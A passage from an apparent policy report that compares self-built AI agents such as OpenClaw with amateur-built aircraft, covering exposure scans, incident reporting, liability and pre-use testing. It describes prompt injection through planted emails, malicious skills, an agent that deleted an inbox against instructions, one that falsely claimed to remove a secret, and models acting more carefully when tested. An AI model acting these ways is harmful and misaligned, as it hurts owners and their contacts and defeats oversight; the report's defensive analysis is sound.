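Part of the spread arises because some counts are running totals and others are snapshots. In the Ollama study, Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 addresses over the year but only 16,059 on the last day, and about a quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day. Counts also depend on whether the unit is an address or an instance, as SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 instances per address. Some scanners recognise the software by page titles or patterns in the machine's response, while others require a response that includes the software's name. CyberDesserts says that results from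 different methods on the same day can differ by a factor of 1,000.

The two late-March figures came from the same index within days of each other, yet one is about eight times the other. The figure of 63,070 is more trustworthy because its query and dates are public. CyberDesserts's conclusion that exposure fell by 53 percent in six weeks is less convincing, because it compares this figure with SecurityScorecard's 135,000, which came from a different scanner. That difference could account for some or all of the fall. Bitsight's dashboard is better evidence of a decline because it compares one company's observations over time. Its total fell by about 27 percent between the June and July copies, and China accounted for more than half of the drop.

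An exposed agent isn't necessarily open to takeover, since Censys found that most exposed instances still required a token. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats the half-million figure and reports that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of them, or about 3 percent, through known flaws. The scans also miss agents that run on a home network or behind a protective relay. An agent drops out of the count when its owner closes the port, but it keeps all its permissions and can still install a malicious skill or obey a planted email. The number of exposed instances is therefore a reasonable measure of one kind of carelessness, but not of how many agents are in use.

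### What the existing records leave out

US crash files cover what failed, the phase of flight, the injuries, the hours on the airframe and the pilot's experience in that type of aircraft. Agents have two kinds of public record, both much less detailed.

Incident monitors collect news reports of harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that labels each entry with the type of harm, the industry and the group affected. An AI system writes much of the text. One entry, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks*, covers more than 1,800 exposed instances that leaked credentials. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) treats what may be the same wave of exposure as a separate event. OECD's *Global Security Risks and Attacks Linked to OpenClaw AI Agent* combines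 malicious add-ons, prompt injection and the official response in several countries into a single incident. The number of entries is therefore a count of news topics and gives little indication of how many people suffered a loss.

Vulnerability lists are more exact, but they describe defects rather than harm. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) lists a missing authorization check in OpenClaw's Slack component and rates it as high severity. The number of entries depends heavily on how hard people look. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, 73 of them from one coordinated audit. The breakdown is still useful to maintainers because it shows that just over half of the advisories involved the Gateway's connection interface and the channels that bring in messages. In September the security firm Trail of Bits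 finished an audit that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). That is encouraging, but the drop from 470 to 24 doesn't measure progress, because a single audit isn't comparable to eleven weeks of submissions from many people.

A useful incident file would record who was harmed, whether an attacker was involved, and whether the operator had built the agent. It would also list the framework version, the model, the installed skills, the permissions in force, and the time since the last major change. Investigators could then look for the agent equivalent of a second owner's first flight in an amateur-built aircraft. Even a perfect set of files would provide only the numerator of an incident rate.

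### Measuring use

The largest gap is the lack of a good measure of exposure. Agent hours are a poor equivalent of flight hours, because an agent can be switched on all day and do almost nothing. By default, OpenClaw starts a background check every 30 minutes, so an idle agent logs 24 hours and 48 checks a day. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, people prompted most of what the agents did. Download counts are no better, because one person may download a skill and never use it, while another uses it hourly. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's install counts out of part of their analysis because the reported figures were too low.

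Accidents are better measured against the number of consequential actions the agent takes: messages sent, files changed or deleted, commands run, and payments made. Prompt injections are better measured against the number of items from strangers that the agent reads. The framework already handles every request to use a tool, so it could keep both tallies on the owner's computer without storing any content. A survey could then collect these totals from a sample of owners, giving a rough estimate that would be much better than none. It would share the weaknesses of the FAA's survey of flying hours, and a builder who has rewritten the framework could also remove the counter.

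An invented example shows how much the incident rate depends on the estimated number of agents. Suppose self-built agents cause 50 recorded incidents in a year, each agent takes 1,000 consequential actions, and finished commercial agents have 0.5 incidents per million such actions. One analyst thinks there are 20,000 self-built agents and another thinks there are 500,000, roughly the spread of the published exposure counts.

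| | Low estimate of use | High estimate of use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-built agents | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Consequential actions in the year | 20 million | 500 million |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 50 |
| Incidents per million actions | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Compared with finished agents | Five times as high | One fifth as high |

The first analyst would call for urgent restrictions, and the second would see little reason to worry about hobbyists. The conclusion changes at 100 million actions, so a regulator needs only good evidence of whether the true number of actions is above or below that. Unreported incidents can also change the conclusion. If only one in ten incidents among self-built agents is recorded, the true number of incidents is 500. Even on the high estimate of use, the rate is then 1 per million, twice that of finished agents, assuming that all incidents involving finished agents are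 recorded.

### Getting people to report

Reporting can be mandatory, confidential or no-blame, and one system can combine these. A mandatory system penalises people who don't report, a confidential one conceals the reporter's identity, and a no-blame one does not punish honest mistakes. US aviation uses all three. Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of accidents. NASA has run a confidential scheme for lesser events since 1976. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots promptly report to the scheme, though not for crimes or accidents.

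Mandatory reporting gives the most complete count when an event is hard to hide, as a crash is. Many agent failures are easy to hide, and some owners never notice them. If owners had to report every wrongly deleted file, the serious cases would be hard to find among the trivial ones or, more likely, people would learn to ignore the rule. A better rule would require reports only of substantial harm to other people, such as stolen money or leaked personal data. It could also apply to gatekeeper services, because a bank or an email host may see a pattern of losses that no single owner could.

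Confidential reporting is better at finding causes, especially from near misses. An owner might describe how they nearly approved an agent's request to pay a stranger's invoice, an event that wouldn't appear in any public record. But volunteers aren't a random sample, so their reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

No-blame protection matters most where the reporter's own mistake caused the problem, which is common with exposed instances. Someone who turned off a safety check has little reason to report it if doing so leads to a fine. The protection should cover only regulatory penalties, so that people who lost money can still claim compensation, and it should exclude anyone who meant to cause harm.

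A detailed public account of an attack on an agent can help someone repeat it, a risk that aircraft crash reports mostly don't carry. The body that collects reports would therefore have to send technical details to the framework maintainers first and publish them once a patch was available. It should also keep voluntary reports out of the official incident rate, because a rise in them may only mean that more owners trust the reporting system.

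## Deciding who the builder is and who answers for harm

A person who loses money because of someone else's agent can recover it only from someone the law holds responsible, and a regulator can impose duties only on people or companies it can identify. In US aviation, who counts as an aircraft's builder depends on who did the work. That test is hard to apply to agents because someone can make every important decision about an agent without writing any of its code.

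### How the major portion rule works

The FAA checks that amateurs did more than half of the work by dividing it into fabrication and assembly tasks on a standard checklist and comparing the amateur's share with the total. Fabrication means working a part towards its finished state, for example by cutting, drilling or welding it, and assembly means putting prepared parts together. The checklist leaves out making engines and other parts that builders normally buy, as well as painting, upholstery and installing electronics. Someone building from an evaluated kit can pay for unlimited help with all of these.

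A kit maker can ask the FAA to evaluate a kit before customers start building. Under FAA (2022), the order that governs these evaluations, two evaluators first study the drawings, parts lists and instructions. They then visit the factory or a distributor and go through the checklist with a complete kit, as customers will receive it. If an amateur who follows the instructions could do more than half of the work, the FAA adds the kit to a public list. An unlisted kit can still qualify, but the builder has to prove that it meets the same standard.

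The cap on paid help depends on how much the kit maker has done. If the kit maker has done *k* percent of the tasks and paid helpers do *p* percent, the amateur does the remaining 100 − *k* − *p* percent. That share must be more than 50 percent, so *p* must be less than 50 − *k*. In the FAA's example, the kit maker does 40 percent and the amateur 51, which leaves up to 9 percent for paid help. If the kit is already 49 percent complete, the amateur must do all the rest. A professional may be paid to demonstrate a task, but the amateur gets credit only for doing it afterward. Unpaid help from another builder doesn't count toward *p*.

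The builder's log is the evidence for all this. It should show who did each task, when, where and how, with receipts for any paid help. The notarized statement submitted with the application must also name any paid helpers. Several amateurs can share a project or finish it one after another. Someone who buys a half-built aircraft will have to prove who did the earlier work, so EAA's *FAA 51% Rule* warns against buying one without its log.

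### What the rule is for

The rule keeps companies from selling complete, factory-built aircraft as amateur-built to avoid the approvals that other manufacturers need. This is why an aircraft is ineligible for the amateur category if its owner hired someone else to build most of it.

Even with physical parts, the FAA has found it hard to maintain the distinction between amateur and factory building. In *Notification of Policy Revisions, and Requests for Comments* (2008), published in the Federal Register, it reported that kit makers had been moving more of the fabrication into their factories. With some designs, the amateur fabricated only 10 to 20 percent of the aircraft and mostly assembled prepared parts. A 1987 FAA order had required amateurs to do more than half of the fabrication and more than half of the assembly, but later editing accidentally merged the two requirements. The FAA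 suspended kit evaluations in February 2008 and proposed that amateurs do at least 20 percent of the fabrication and at least 20 percent of the assembly, but the definition in its 2009 guide has no separate minimum for either.

The rule tests who did most of the work, not whether the aircraft is safe. The evaluators do not certify or approve kits, and the FAA doesn't approve amateur designs because the designs vary too much for a common standard to be practical. An aircraft with poor workmanship can pass as long as an amateur did most of the work. If a professional did 15 percent of the tasks on the 40-percent kit, the aircraft would fail, however good the work was.

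An indirect benefit is that people who build an aircraft get to know it. The primary builder can obtain a repairman certificate by showing the FAA that they can judge whether the aircraft is safe to fly. But the builder's knowledge doesn't pass to a later buyer.

### Three tests for the builder of an agent

A share-of-work test would copy the aircraft rule. The woman in the example wrote none of the code for OpenClaw or her three skills, so her share would be zero if the test counted only coding. If it counted only choosing a model, connecting accounts, picking skills and setting permissions, she would have done all the work. A regulator could therefore get either result by choosing which tasks to count. If she asked her agent to write a fourth skill, it would be unclear whether that work was hers. Companies could also get around the test by selling almost finished agents and leaving customers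 a long list of trivial set-up steps.

Under a control test, the builder is whoever can decide which accounts the agent reaches, which commands it runs, how much it spends and whose messages it reads. This test is much closer to what determines the risk. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that an agent's range of actions depends mainly on its tools and its permissions to use them. The woman can decide all four, so she is the builder.

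The control test should depend on who can change the settings, whether or not they do. Otherwise, owners could escape responsibility by accepting every default without paying attention. The test also needs to distinguish builders from people who use a finished commercial assistant, since those users choose some permissions too. A workable distinction is that a supplier sets outer limits on a commercial assistant that the user can't remove, while nobody sets such limits on a self-built agent.

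A supply test depends on whether someone provides agents, or parts of them, to other people. The woman provides nothing, so she would remain an amateur. The framework maintainers and the skill authors are suppliers, even though they charge nothing. Supply matters more for agents than for aircraft because an aircraft builder must build a new machine for each sale, while an agent builder can distribute a thousand copies in an afternoon. The test's weakness is that it does not show who should answer for a private agent that emails strangers.

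The tests give different results when the example changes slightly.

| Case | Share of work | Control over permissions | Supply to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman sets up her own agent | All or none, depending on the checklist | She is the builder | Nobody supplies a finished agent |
| A neighbour sets it up for a fee and gives her the settings | The neighbour did the work | She is the builder | The neighbour is a supplier |
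| She sells 50 laptops with copies of her agent | She did the work | Each buyer is a builder | She is a supplier |

The neighbour's case is a good reason not to copy the aircraft rule. Paying an expert to secure an agent is a sensible precaution, and a share-of-work test would penalise it. It would be better to give the everyday duties to whoever controls the agent, and to hold whoever supplies it to stricter terms than an amateur.

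### Who could answer for a loss

Suppose a stranger emails the example agent a delivery notice that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and asks 40 of the woman's contacts for money in her name, and a former colleague sends 900 dollars. The stranger is the main culprit but will probably never be found.

The woman is the obvious person to answer for the loss, because she let the agent read strangers' email and send messages without approval. If she had set the agent up for her father, he would be the operator, and he might have told it to stop asking for approval. The framework maintainers chose the default settings and could have made approval harder to switch off. A skill author would share the blame if, say, the price-comparison skill included an instruction to act on whatever sellers wrote. The model provider probably has the most money, and its model failed to distinguish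 a stranger's text from the owner's wishes. But no provider has solved prompt injection, so it is hard to call one model defective for being vulnerable to it.

### European law

The EU AI Act mostly sets duties in advance and assigns them by role. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current text. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and left the roles and exemptions below unchanged.

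A provider is someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, even for free. A deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act's article on scope repeats this personal-use exclusion, again only for the obligations of deployers.

This leaves an odd gap, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A hobbyist who writes an agent and runs it at home under a name of their own could arguably be its provider, even with no customers. This matters little at present. The heaviest duties, which the amendments postponed, apply to high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, and the example agent isn't one. The woman may also be a deployer, because her use isn't purely personal if the invoices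 the agent files belong to a business. She would have few duties as a deployer, since most of those also concern high-risk systems.

The open-source exemption covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences. It doesn't apply if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under the Act's prohibitions or transparency duties. OpenClaw's maintainers therefore have few duties under the Act for the framework alone. Makers of high-risk systems need written agreements with their suppliers. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

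The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

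The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the directive, roughly define where commercial activity begins. Publishing code in an open repository is not commercial by itself, and non-profit organisations are normally exempt. Charging for software is commercial, and so is taking personal data in exchange for it, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. OpenClaw's foundation is therefore probably exempt. A company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product is liable for defects in the whole product, including OpenClaw.

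The directive's definition of a manufacturer also covers the woman, because it includes someone who makes a product for their own use. But she has a defence, because manufacturers aren't liable if they never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and both terms require a commercial activity. This is in effect a supply test, and it also protects someone who substantially modifies a product and keeps it at home.

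It compensates people for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, such as family photographs that an agent deleted and that cost money to recover, but not for purely financial loss or breaches of privacy. It probably wouldn't cover the former colleague's 900 dollars or a leaked inbox, even if a company had sold the agent.

Where the directive does apply, it helps claimants in two ways that are relevant to agents. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer also can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the damage. National rules on negligence and contract still apply, so the colleague's best claim in Europe would be against the woman under those rules.

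### American law and Singapore's guidance

US liability law varies by state, but its main features are similar. To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. Product liability covers businesses that sell or distribute products, so it wouldn't normally apply to someone who keeps a home-built agent to herself. It is unclear how courts would treat a free framework. Both kinds of claim often fail when the only loss is money, which would again be a problem for the colleague.

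Agents make negligence harder to apply because they may do something the owner never chose. *Acting with AI* (2026) sorts cases by how the person and the agent interacted. If the person used the agent purely as a tool, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. If the two planned the action together, the closest precedents are those on independent contractors and professional malpractice. If the agent drifted into doing something else on its own, the paper compares it to an employee who leaves the job to run a private errand. An employer may not be liable for such an errand, so the paper turns to strict product liability instead. Summer Yue's agent clearly drifted in this way when it deleted the inbox, but when an agent is built on a free framework, there may be no seller to sue.

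Singapore has the most detailed official guidance on agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and the IMDA has since updated it, adding a case study on OpenClaw. The guidance is for organisations and does not create liability. Its basic position is that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It distinguishes between model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers and deployers, and treats an organisation that builds and runs its own agent as both system provider and deployer.

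That double role describes a home builder well. The guidance on suppliers is less useful at home. It recommends contracts that divide responsibility, and reconsidering the project if they leave gaps, but the woman in the example has no such contract with the three strangers who wrote her agent's skills.

### Strict liability and the owner's incentives

Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. At the 2026 We Robot conference, Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo compared AI with two nineteenth-century technologies, as reported in net.wars' *The railway and the balloon*. Hot air balloons were hard to control, so American law held balloonists strictly liable for any damage they caused on landing. Railways were far more disruptive but more predictable, and their owners paid only if they had been negligent.

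By that standard, a self-built agent with broad permissions is more like a balloon, because its owner can't predict how it will respond to a cleverly written email, and the people it writes to can do little to protect themselves. An agent that only sorts mail into folders is closer to a railway. The comparison is therefore a good argument for strict liability for some agents, depending on what they are allowed to do.

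The economic argument is that people take more risks when others bear the cost, which Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* applies to AI companies. To use made-up numbers for an individual owner, suppose an agent that sends email unchecked has a 2 percent chance each year of an incident that costs other people 10,000 dollars and its owner 1,000. Checking outgoing messages takes time worth 50 dollars a year and lowers the chance to 0.5 percent. The table gives the owner's expected yearly cost, including their own losses, their time and any compensation, assuming that courts consider it negligent not to check.

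| Rule | Owner doesn't check | Owner checks |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $20 | $55 |
| Negligence, every victim claims | $220 | $55 |
| Strict liability, every victim claims | $220 | $105 |
| Negligence, one victim in ten claims | $40 | $55 |
| Strict liability, one victim in ten claims | $40 | $60 |

Without liability, the owner saves money by not checking, although this raises the total cost to everyone from 105 dollars to 220. Either kind of liability makes checking the cheaper choice for the owner if every victim claims. Even when the owner is careful, 50 dollars of expected harm remains, which the victims pay for under negligence and the owner pays for under strict liability. An owner under strict liability would therefore switch off an agent worth less than 105 dollars a year to them. This is an advantage of strict liability, because such an agent costs more than it is worth.

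But neither rule works if only one victim in ten can find the owner and make a claim. Making owners traceable may therefore matter more than which rule is chosen.

### Whether a pilot's own risk makes the difference

An amateur pilot has a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the law. A common objection to the aircraft comparison is that agent owners have no such reason, so they need stricter liability. In the example above, an owner would check messages without any liability if an incident cost them more than about 3,300 dollars, and a pilot has far more than that at stake.

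Some agent owners also have a lot to lose. The malicious skills on ClawHub stole their users' passwords and crypto wallets. The objection is much stronger when the harm falls on others, such as when an agent leaks a friend's medical details. A crash that hurts someone on the ground usually hurts the pilot too, but an agent can harm hundreds of people without its owner noticing.

The accident record also shows that self-interest achieves little on its own. Some pilots took off with loose fuel fittings, and others crashed on their first flight after buying an aircraft. They presumably wanted to survive, but they didn't know about the fault or how the aircraft handled. Strict liability also relies on self-interest, so it won't help owners who don't know that their agent is exposed.

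### Negligence, or no new law

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against strict liability for every AI harm. It acknowledges the appeal of strict liability and concedes that it is hard to say how a self-driving car could be negligent, or to prove that a neural network is defective. These difficulties are smaller for self-built agents, because a court can look at what the owner did. The court doesn't need a theory of neural networks to decide that an owner was careless to switch off the device check and set the password to "a".

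A negligence rule also lets careful people keep their hobby without paying for every accident. This matters most after an attack, when the agent's owner may also be a victim. Making her pay for a flaw that nobody had discovered would be harsh, and it would not have led her to take any precaution, except perhaps not running an agent at all.

Strict liability for suppliers could also penalise developers for adding safety measures that reduce harm but don't eliminate it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this a "perfection tax". If a developer programs a safety measure to prevent a certain harm, a court could treat every failure to prevent it as a malfunction. Framework maintainers might respond by promising less protection.

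The main weakness of negligence is that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care for someone who builds an agent at home. Courts could measure an owner's conduct against a short official list of precautions. Without one, the early cases would be expensive to argue, so few people would sue over 900 dollars.

Others would leave the law as it is. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that courts designed tort rules to be flexible and that there is no evidence they will fail for AI. According to a Stanford white paper described in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. This is persuasive when the owner is known, because a court would not need to rule on machine autonomy to hold the woman responsible for an agent that writes in her name.

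This argument is less persuasive when nobody can find the owner. According to an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), five liability doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, all fail when no developer or deployer can be identified. An agent running on a rented server under an anonymous account could easily be such a case. New liability rules alone wouldn't solve this problem, since strict liability also requires a defendant.

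Different harms may need different rules, as Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue for AI in general in *Untangling AI Liability*. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue recommends rules for financial AI that include strict liability for execution failures. One compromise for self-built agents would be strict liability up to a modest fixed sum when an agent sends money or messages without its owner's authority, with liability above that sum only for negligence. The colleague could then recover the 900 dollars without proving fault, and a careful hobbyist wouldn't risk losing a house. The law would have to cover purely financial losses explicitly, or the colleague would still get nothing.

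### Insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the person responsible can't pay. Insurance could solve this, and insurers can encourage precautions, as aircraft insurers do when they require pilots to train. An insurer could charge less for an agent that needs approval before it pays anyone.

Existing household insurance policies are a poor fit for AI agents. In the United States, they typically cover liability for bodily injury and property damage, while the likely harms from an agent are lost money and leaked data. Insurers also lack the figures on use and losses that they need to set a price.

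A harder problem is that many agents can fail at once. If an insurer covers 100,000 agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a 5,000-dollar loss, it can expect about 100 claims a year, or 500,000 dollars in total. It can cover them by charging each owner 5 dollars a year plus costs, and if the losses are independent, the number of claims will rarely be far from 100. But if one flaw in a shared framework let attackers cause the same loss through a fifth of the agents in a single day, the claims would come to 100 million dollars, or 200 years of those premiums. The insurer would have to exclude such events, limit its total payout or buy cover from larger insurers, which would leave gaps in coverage or raise the price.

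Compulsory insurance would also be hard to enforce against owners who can't be identified. Rachum-Twaig (2020) concludes that mandatory no-fault insurance doesn't adequately solve the liability problems of AI-based robots, and that neither strict liability nor negligence does either. Requiring insurance from people who supply agents commercially would be more practical, since they have customers and are easier to find. A bank could also require insurance before letting an agent spend money.

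The European Union's directive allows member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot get compensation in any of these ways. These schemes cover only damage from defective products, so a scheme for self-built agents would need its own legal basis. It would also need funding, which could come from a levy on commercial model providers. The levy would spread the cost widely, but careful and careless owners would contribute the same amount unless the provider could tell them apart.

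## Inspecting and testing an agent before ordinary use

Liability and insurance deal with losses after they happen, but the aircraft rule also tries to prevent them by requiring an inspection and then a period of restricted flying before ordinary use. An agent's builder could do something similar at home in an afternoon. It is harder to say how long the result would stay valid, because an agent may change the next day, whereas an aircraft changes little after its inspection.

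### One inspection of the finished aircraft

The FAA order *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*, which the agency revised twice in 2026, sets out the US procedure. An FAA inspector, or a private inspector authorised by the agency, examines the aircraft once, after the builder has finished it. The inspector first checks the papers, which must include the evidence of who did the work, a record that the aircraft was weighed, and the owner's statement that it has passed a full check and is safe to operate. A mechanic does not have to countersign that statement.

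The inspector then examines the aircraft. In 2012, according to the NTSB, the minimum checks included whether the flight controls, engine, propeller and instruments worked, whether the cockpit controls were clearly marked, and whether any parachute that used an explosive charge carried warning marks. The builder must correct every fault before receiving the certificate. But inspectors should not ask for excessive disassembly if the builder can document earlier checks. As a result, they do not see many parts of the aircraft.

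The FAA normally checks neither the design nor the work in progress, so any earlier inspection is up to the builder. Of the 102 builders whose own aircraft had accidents in 2011, only 24 percent reported that an expert had inspected the work in progress.

Canada starts overseeing amateur-built aircraft earlier than the United States does. When the NTSB compared the two systems in 2012, a Canadian builder had to file a letter of intent before starting, pass an inspection of workmanship before covering the structure, and hand in the results of a fuel-system test at the final inspection. The United States also required an inspection before covering until 1990. In Britain, before the first flight, the builder had to write a preliminary flight manual and agree the flight-test programme and the choice of test pilot with the regulator's test pilot.

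Dropping the earlier inspection may have done little harm. AOPA's *NTSB issues amateur-built aircraft safety recommendations* reports that only one of the 224 accidents in 2011 resulted from structural failure. A Canadian inspector who looks inside the structure might also notice a badly routed fuel line, so the earlier inspection could still prevent some engine failures, but testing the fuel system is a more direct way to find such faults.

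### What the NTSB proposed and what the FAA adopted

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2012) asked the FAA to add such a test and more supervision of test flying. The FAA has required little of this.

| NTSB proposal in 2012 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Builders test the fuel system and submit the results | The FAA recommends that inspectors obtain a report, but does not require one |
| Builders submit a flight-test plan for the FAA to accept | Not adopted |
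| The FAA reviews the test results and flight manual before Phase II | Not adopted; the builder certifies that testing is complete |
| The FAA clarifies when a second pilot may help with test flights | Adopted through an additional-pilot programme |

In the fuel test, the builder measures how much fuel reaches the engine and compares it with what the engine burns on take-off. The FAA recommends a flow of at least 125 percent of the amount burned in an aeroplane with a fuel pump, and 150 percent in one that relies on gravity. The FAA's *Draft Order 8130.2M*, the public draft of the August revision, still only recommended the report.

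FAA (2023) told its offices that builders do not have to create, submit or use a formal test plan, although it strongly encouraged them to have one. In the EAA's 2011 survey, 84 percent of builders described their plans as very or somewhat detailed, but NTSB investigators found no consistent evidence of such plans in the files on the 2011 accidents.

The EAA had opposed new testing rules from the start. Its then-president, Rod Hightower, said in AVweb's *EAA Responds To NTSB Report* that "Education, versus new regulation, is a better solution". The association then published a flight-test manual and ran other training. According to the EAA, the NTSB's chairman later wrote that this work went beyond the board's recommendations. Fatal accidents have fallen by nearly half since 2011 without the compulsory measures, which is evidence that the measures weren't essential, but not that they would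 have been useless. A fuel-flow test, for example, is little trouble for a builder.

### Phase I

During Phase I, an aircraft may fly only by day, in clear weather, and over open water or sparsely populated land with light air traffic. It may carry only people essential to the flight. Until this year, the FAA also assigned each aircraft a specific test area. Under the August order, pilots can choose any area that meets these conditions, though the FAA may still assign one for safety (EAA, *FAA Issues Order 8130.2M*, 2026).

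The standard test period is 25 hours for an aircraft with an unaltered, certified combination of engine and propeller, and 40 hours for most others. Gliders, balloons and airships need 10 hours and at least five take-offs and landings. The August draft kept all these figures. According to an EAA guide, an aircraft whose certified engine has outstanding safety directives also needs 40 hours. The equivalent for an agent would be a longer test period because of a missing security patch.

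The NTSB noted that the FAA gave no basis for the number of hours. They are too few to measure an accident rate. At the 2010 average of 21 accidents per 100,000 hours, an aircraft would have less than a 1 percent chance of an accident in 40 hours. Even an aircraft ten times as dangerous would have about a 92 percent chance of completing them without an accident. Phase I is useful because a pilot looking for loose fittings and bad handling may find them in that time.

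The builder ends Phase I by certifying in the aircraft's logbook that it has completed the required hours, is controllable at all normal speeds and in all the manoeuvres it will fly, and has no hazardous characteristics. The entry, which nobody at the FAA has to check, also records the stalling speed and the best climbing speeds, with the weight and balance at which the pilot measured them.

The NTSB's detailed count of accidents in 2011 included 34 in Phase I, about one in seven of the total, and eight of those 34 were fatal. Eleven began with an engine failure and ten with a loss of control. The builder was flying in 29 of the 34, and the pilots had a median of four hours in that type of aircraft.

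Since 2023, builders have been able to complete a list of flight-test tasks instead of flying a fixed number of test hours. The FAA's *Amateur-Built Aircraft and Ultralight Flight Testing Handbook* (2023) lists the tasks. According to the EAA, there are 17, and the builder must also write an operating handbook for the aircraft. The FAA expects some aircraft to need less than the old 25 or 40 hours and others to need more. General Aviation News (2023) reported that kit makers and owners' clubs can also write test plans, provided the plans cover the prescribed tasks.

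The task list is a better model for testing agents than a fixed number of hours. A pilot can fly 40 hours in gentle circles and learn little about how the aircraft behaves near a stall. Similarly, an agent can run for 40 hours and only check an empty inbox. The handbook would also help later owners.

### How a major change restarts testing

The owner of an amateur-built aircraft may modify it, but a major change sends it back to Phase I. *Operating Limitations*, a magazine column for home builders, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and every other change as major. The FAA has no official definition of "appreciable", so the column suggests that owners who have to think hard about whether a change is minor should treat it as major.

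The owner describes the change in the logbook and then flies under the Phase I restrictions for at least five hours, or longer if the local FAA office asks for it. At the end, the owner signs the same statement as after the first test period. Under the version of the rule in the column, the owner also had to get the office to agree to the test area. Under the August draft, the owner is to notify the office and get a written response.

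The FAA has changed how closely it supervises major changes to amateur-built aircraft several times. Until the early 1980s, any major change cancelled the aircraft's certificate, and the FAA had to inspect the whole aircraft again. For much of the 1980s and 1990s, owners needed a written reply from the FAA, which set the tests case by case. Aircraft certified between late 1999 and January 2003 received limitations that let the owner make any major change and retest the aircraft without contacting the FAA. Old limitations stay with an aircraft until its owner applies for new ones, so aircraft at the same airport may be subject to different rules.

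### The same steps for an agent

Each step has a fairly close equivalent.

| Aircraft | Agent |
|---|---|
| Builder's log | A saved list of the framework version, model, skills, accounts and permissions |
| Inspection of the finished aircraft | A configuration check, which compares the settings with a list of safe ones |
| Fuel-flow test | A test that the stop command and approval prompts work |
| Phase I flying area | Dummy accounts, then real accounts with outgoing messages held as drafts |
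| No passengers | No other people's data, and no messages to real people |
| Seventeen flight-test tasks | A written test plan |
| Logbook entry | A signed and dated record of the results |
| Five hours after a major change | A repeat of the tests that the change could affect |

Agents are easier to inspect and test than amateur-built aircraft in two respects. Software can keep the log automatically, while an aircraft builder has to keep it by hand for years. A builder can also deliberately make an agent fail many times on a dummy account without hurting anyone, whereas an unexpected failure during a test flight may kill the pilot. Regulators could therefore reasonably rely more on testing for agents than the FAA does for aircraft.

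Hidden parts are a bigger problem for agents, however, because whoever wrote a malicious skill hid the defect on purpose, while nobody deliberately weakens the covered structure of an amateur-built aircraft. Reading a skill's instructions and code before installing it may therefore be even more useful than inspecting an aircraft's structure before it is covered.

### What the checks can and cannot find

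A configuration check can find a control interface open to the internet, a disabled device check, a one-letter password, a framework version with a known flaw, or a skill already listed as malicious. It takes minutes, and a program can do it. But it can't show what the model will do with the text it reads. Summer Yue's agent, which ignored an instruction to confirm before acting, might have passed such a check.

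A trial with dummy accounts can show that an agent obeys instructions in a stranger's email, discloses a planted secret, deletes more than it should or keeps going after being told to stop. It can also catch false reports. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent said it had removed a secret that was still in the mailbox.

Neither method reliably finds an undiscovered flaw in the framework, or a skill that is harmless until its author changes it. A model may also detect that the dummy accounts are part of a test and act more carefully than usual.

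Rare failures are hard to find too. If an agent obeys a fraction *p* of planted instructions, its chance of resisting all *n* of them in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that obeys 5 percent would pass a test of 20 emails about 36 percent of the time. One that obeys 14 percent would still pass about 5 percent of the time, so a pass gives the builder 95 percent confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 14 percent. To be equally confident that it is no higher than 1 percent, the builder would need about 300 emails, which is practical only if a program sends them and checks the results. The calculation also assumes that the test emails resemble real attacks, but attackers keep rewriting their messages until one works, so a pass is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

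### A test plan for the example agent

The woman in the invented example could test her agent in about three hours, after an hour of preparation.

She first creates a mailbox of invented messages, one containing a false bank account number. She sets up a second address so that she can write to the agent as a stranger. She gives the agent a prepaid card with 20 dollars and sets a spending limit of 10 dollars for the trial. The agent runs on a wiped laptop, or under a separate user account that can't open her real files. It must have the same model, skills and permissions that she plans to use afterwards, because changing any of them would make it a different agent.

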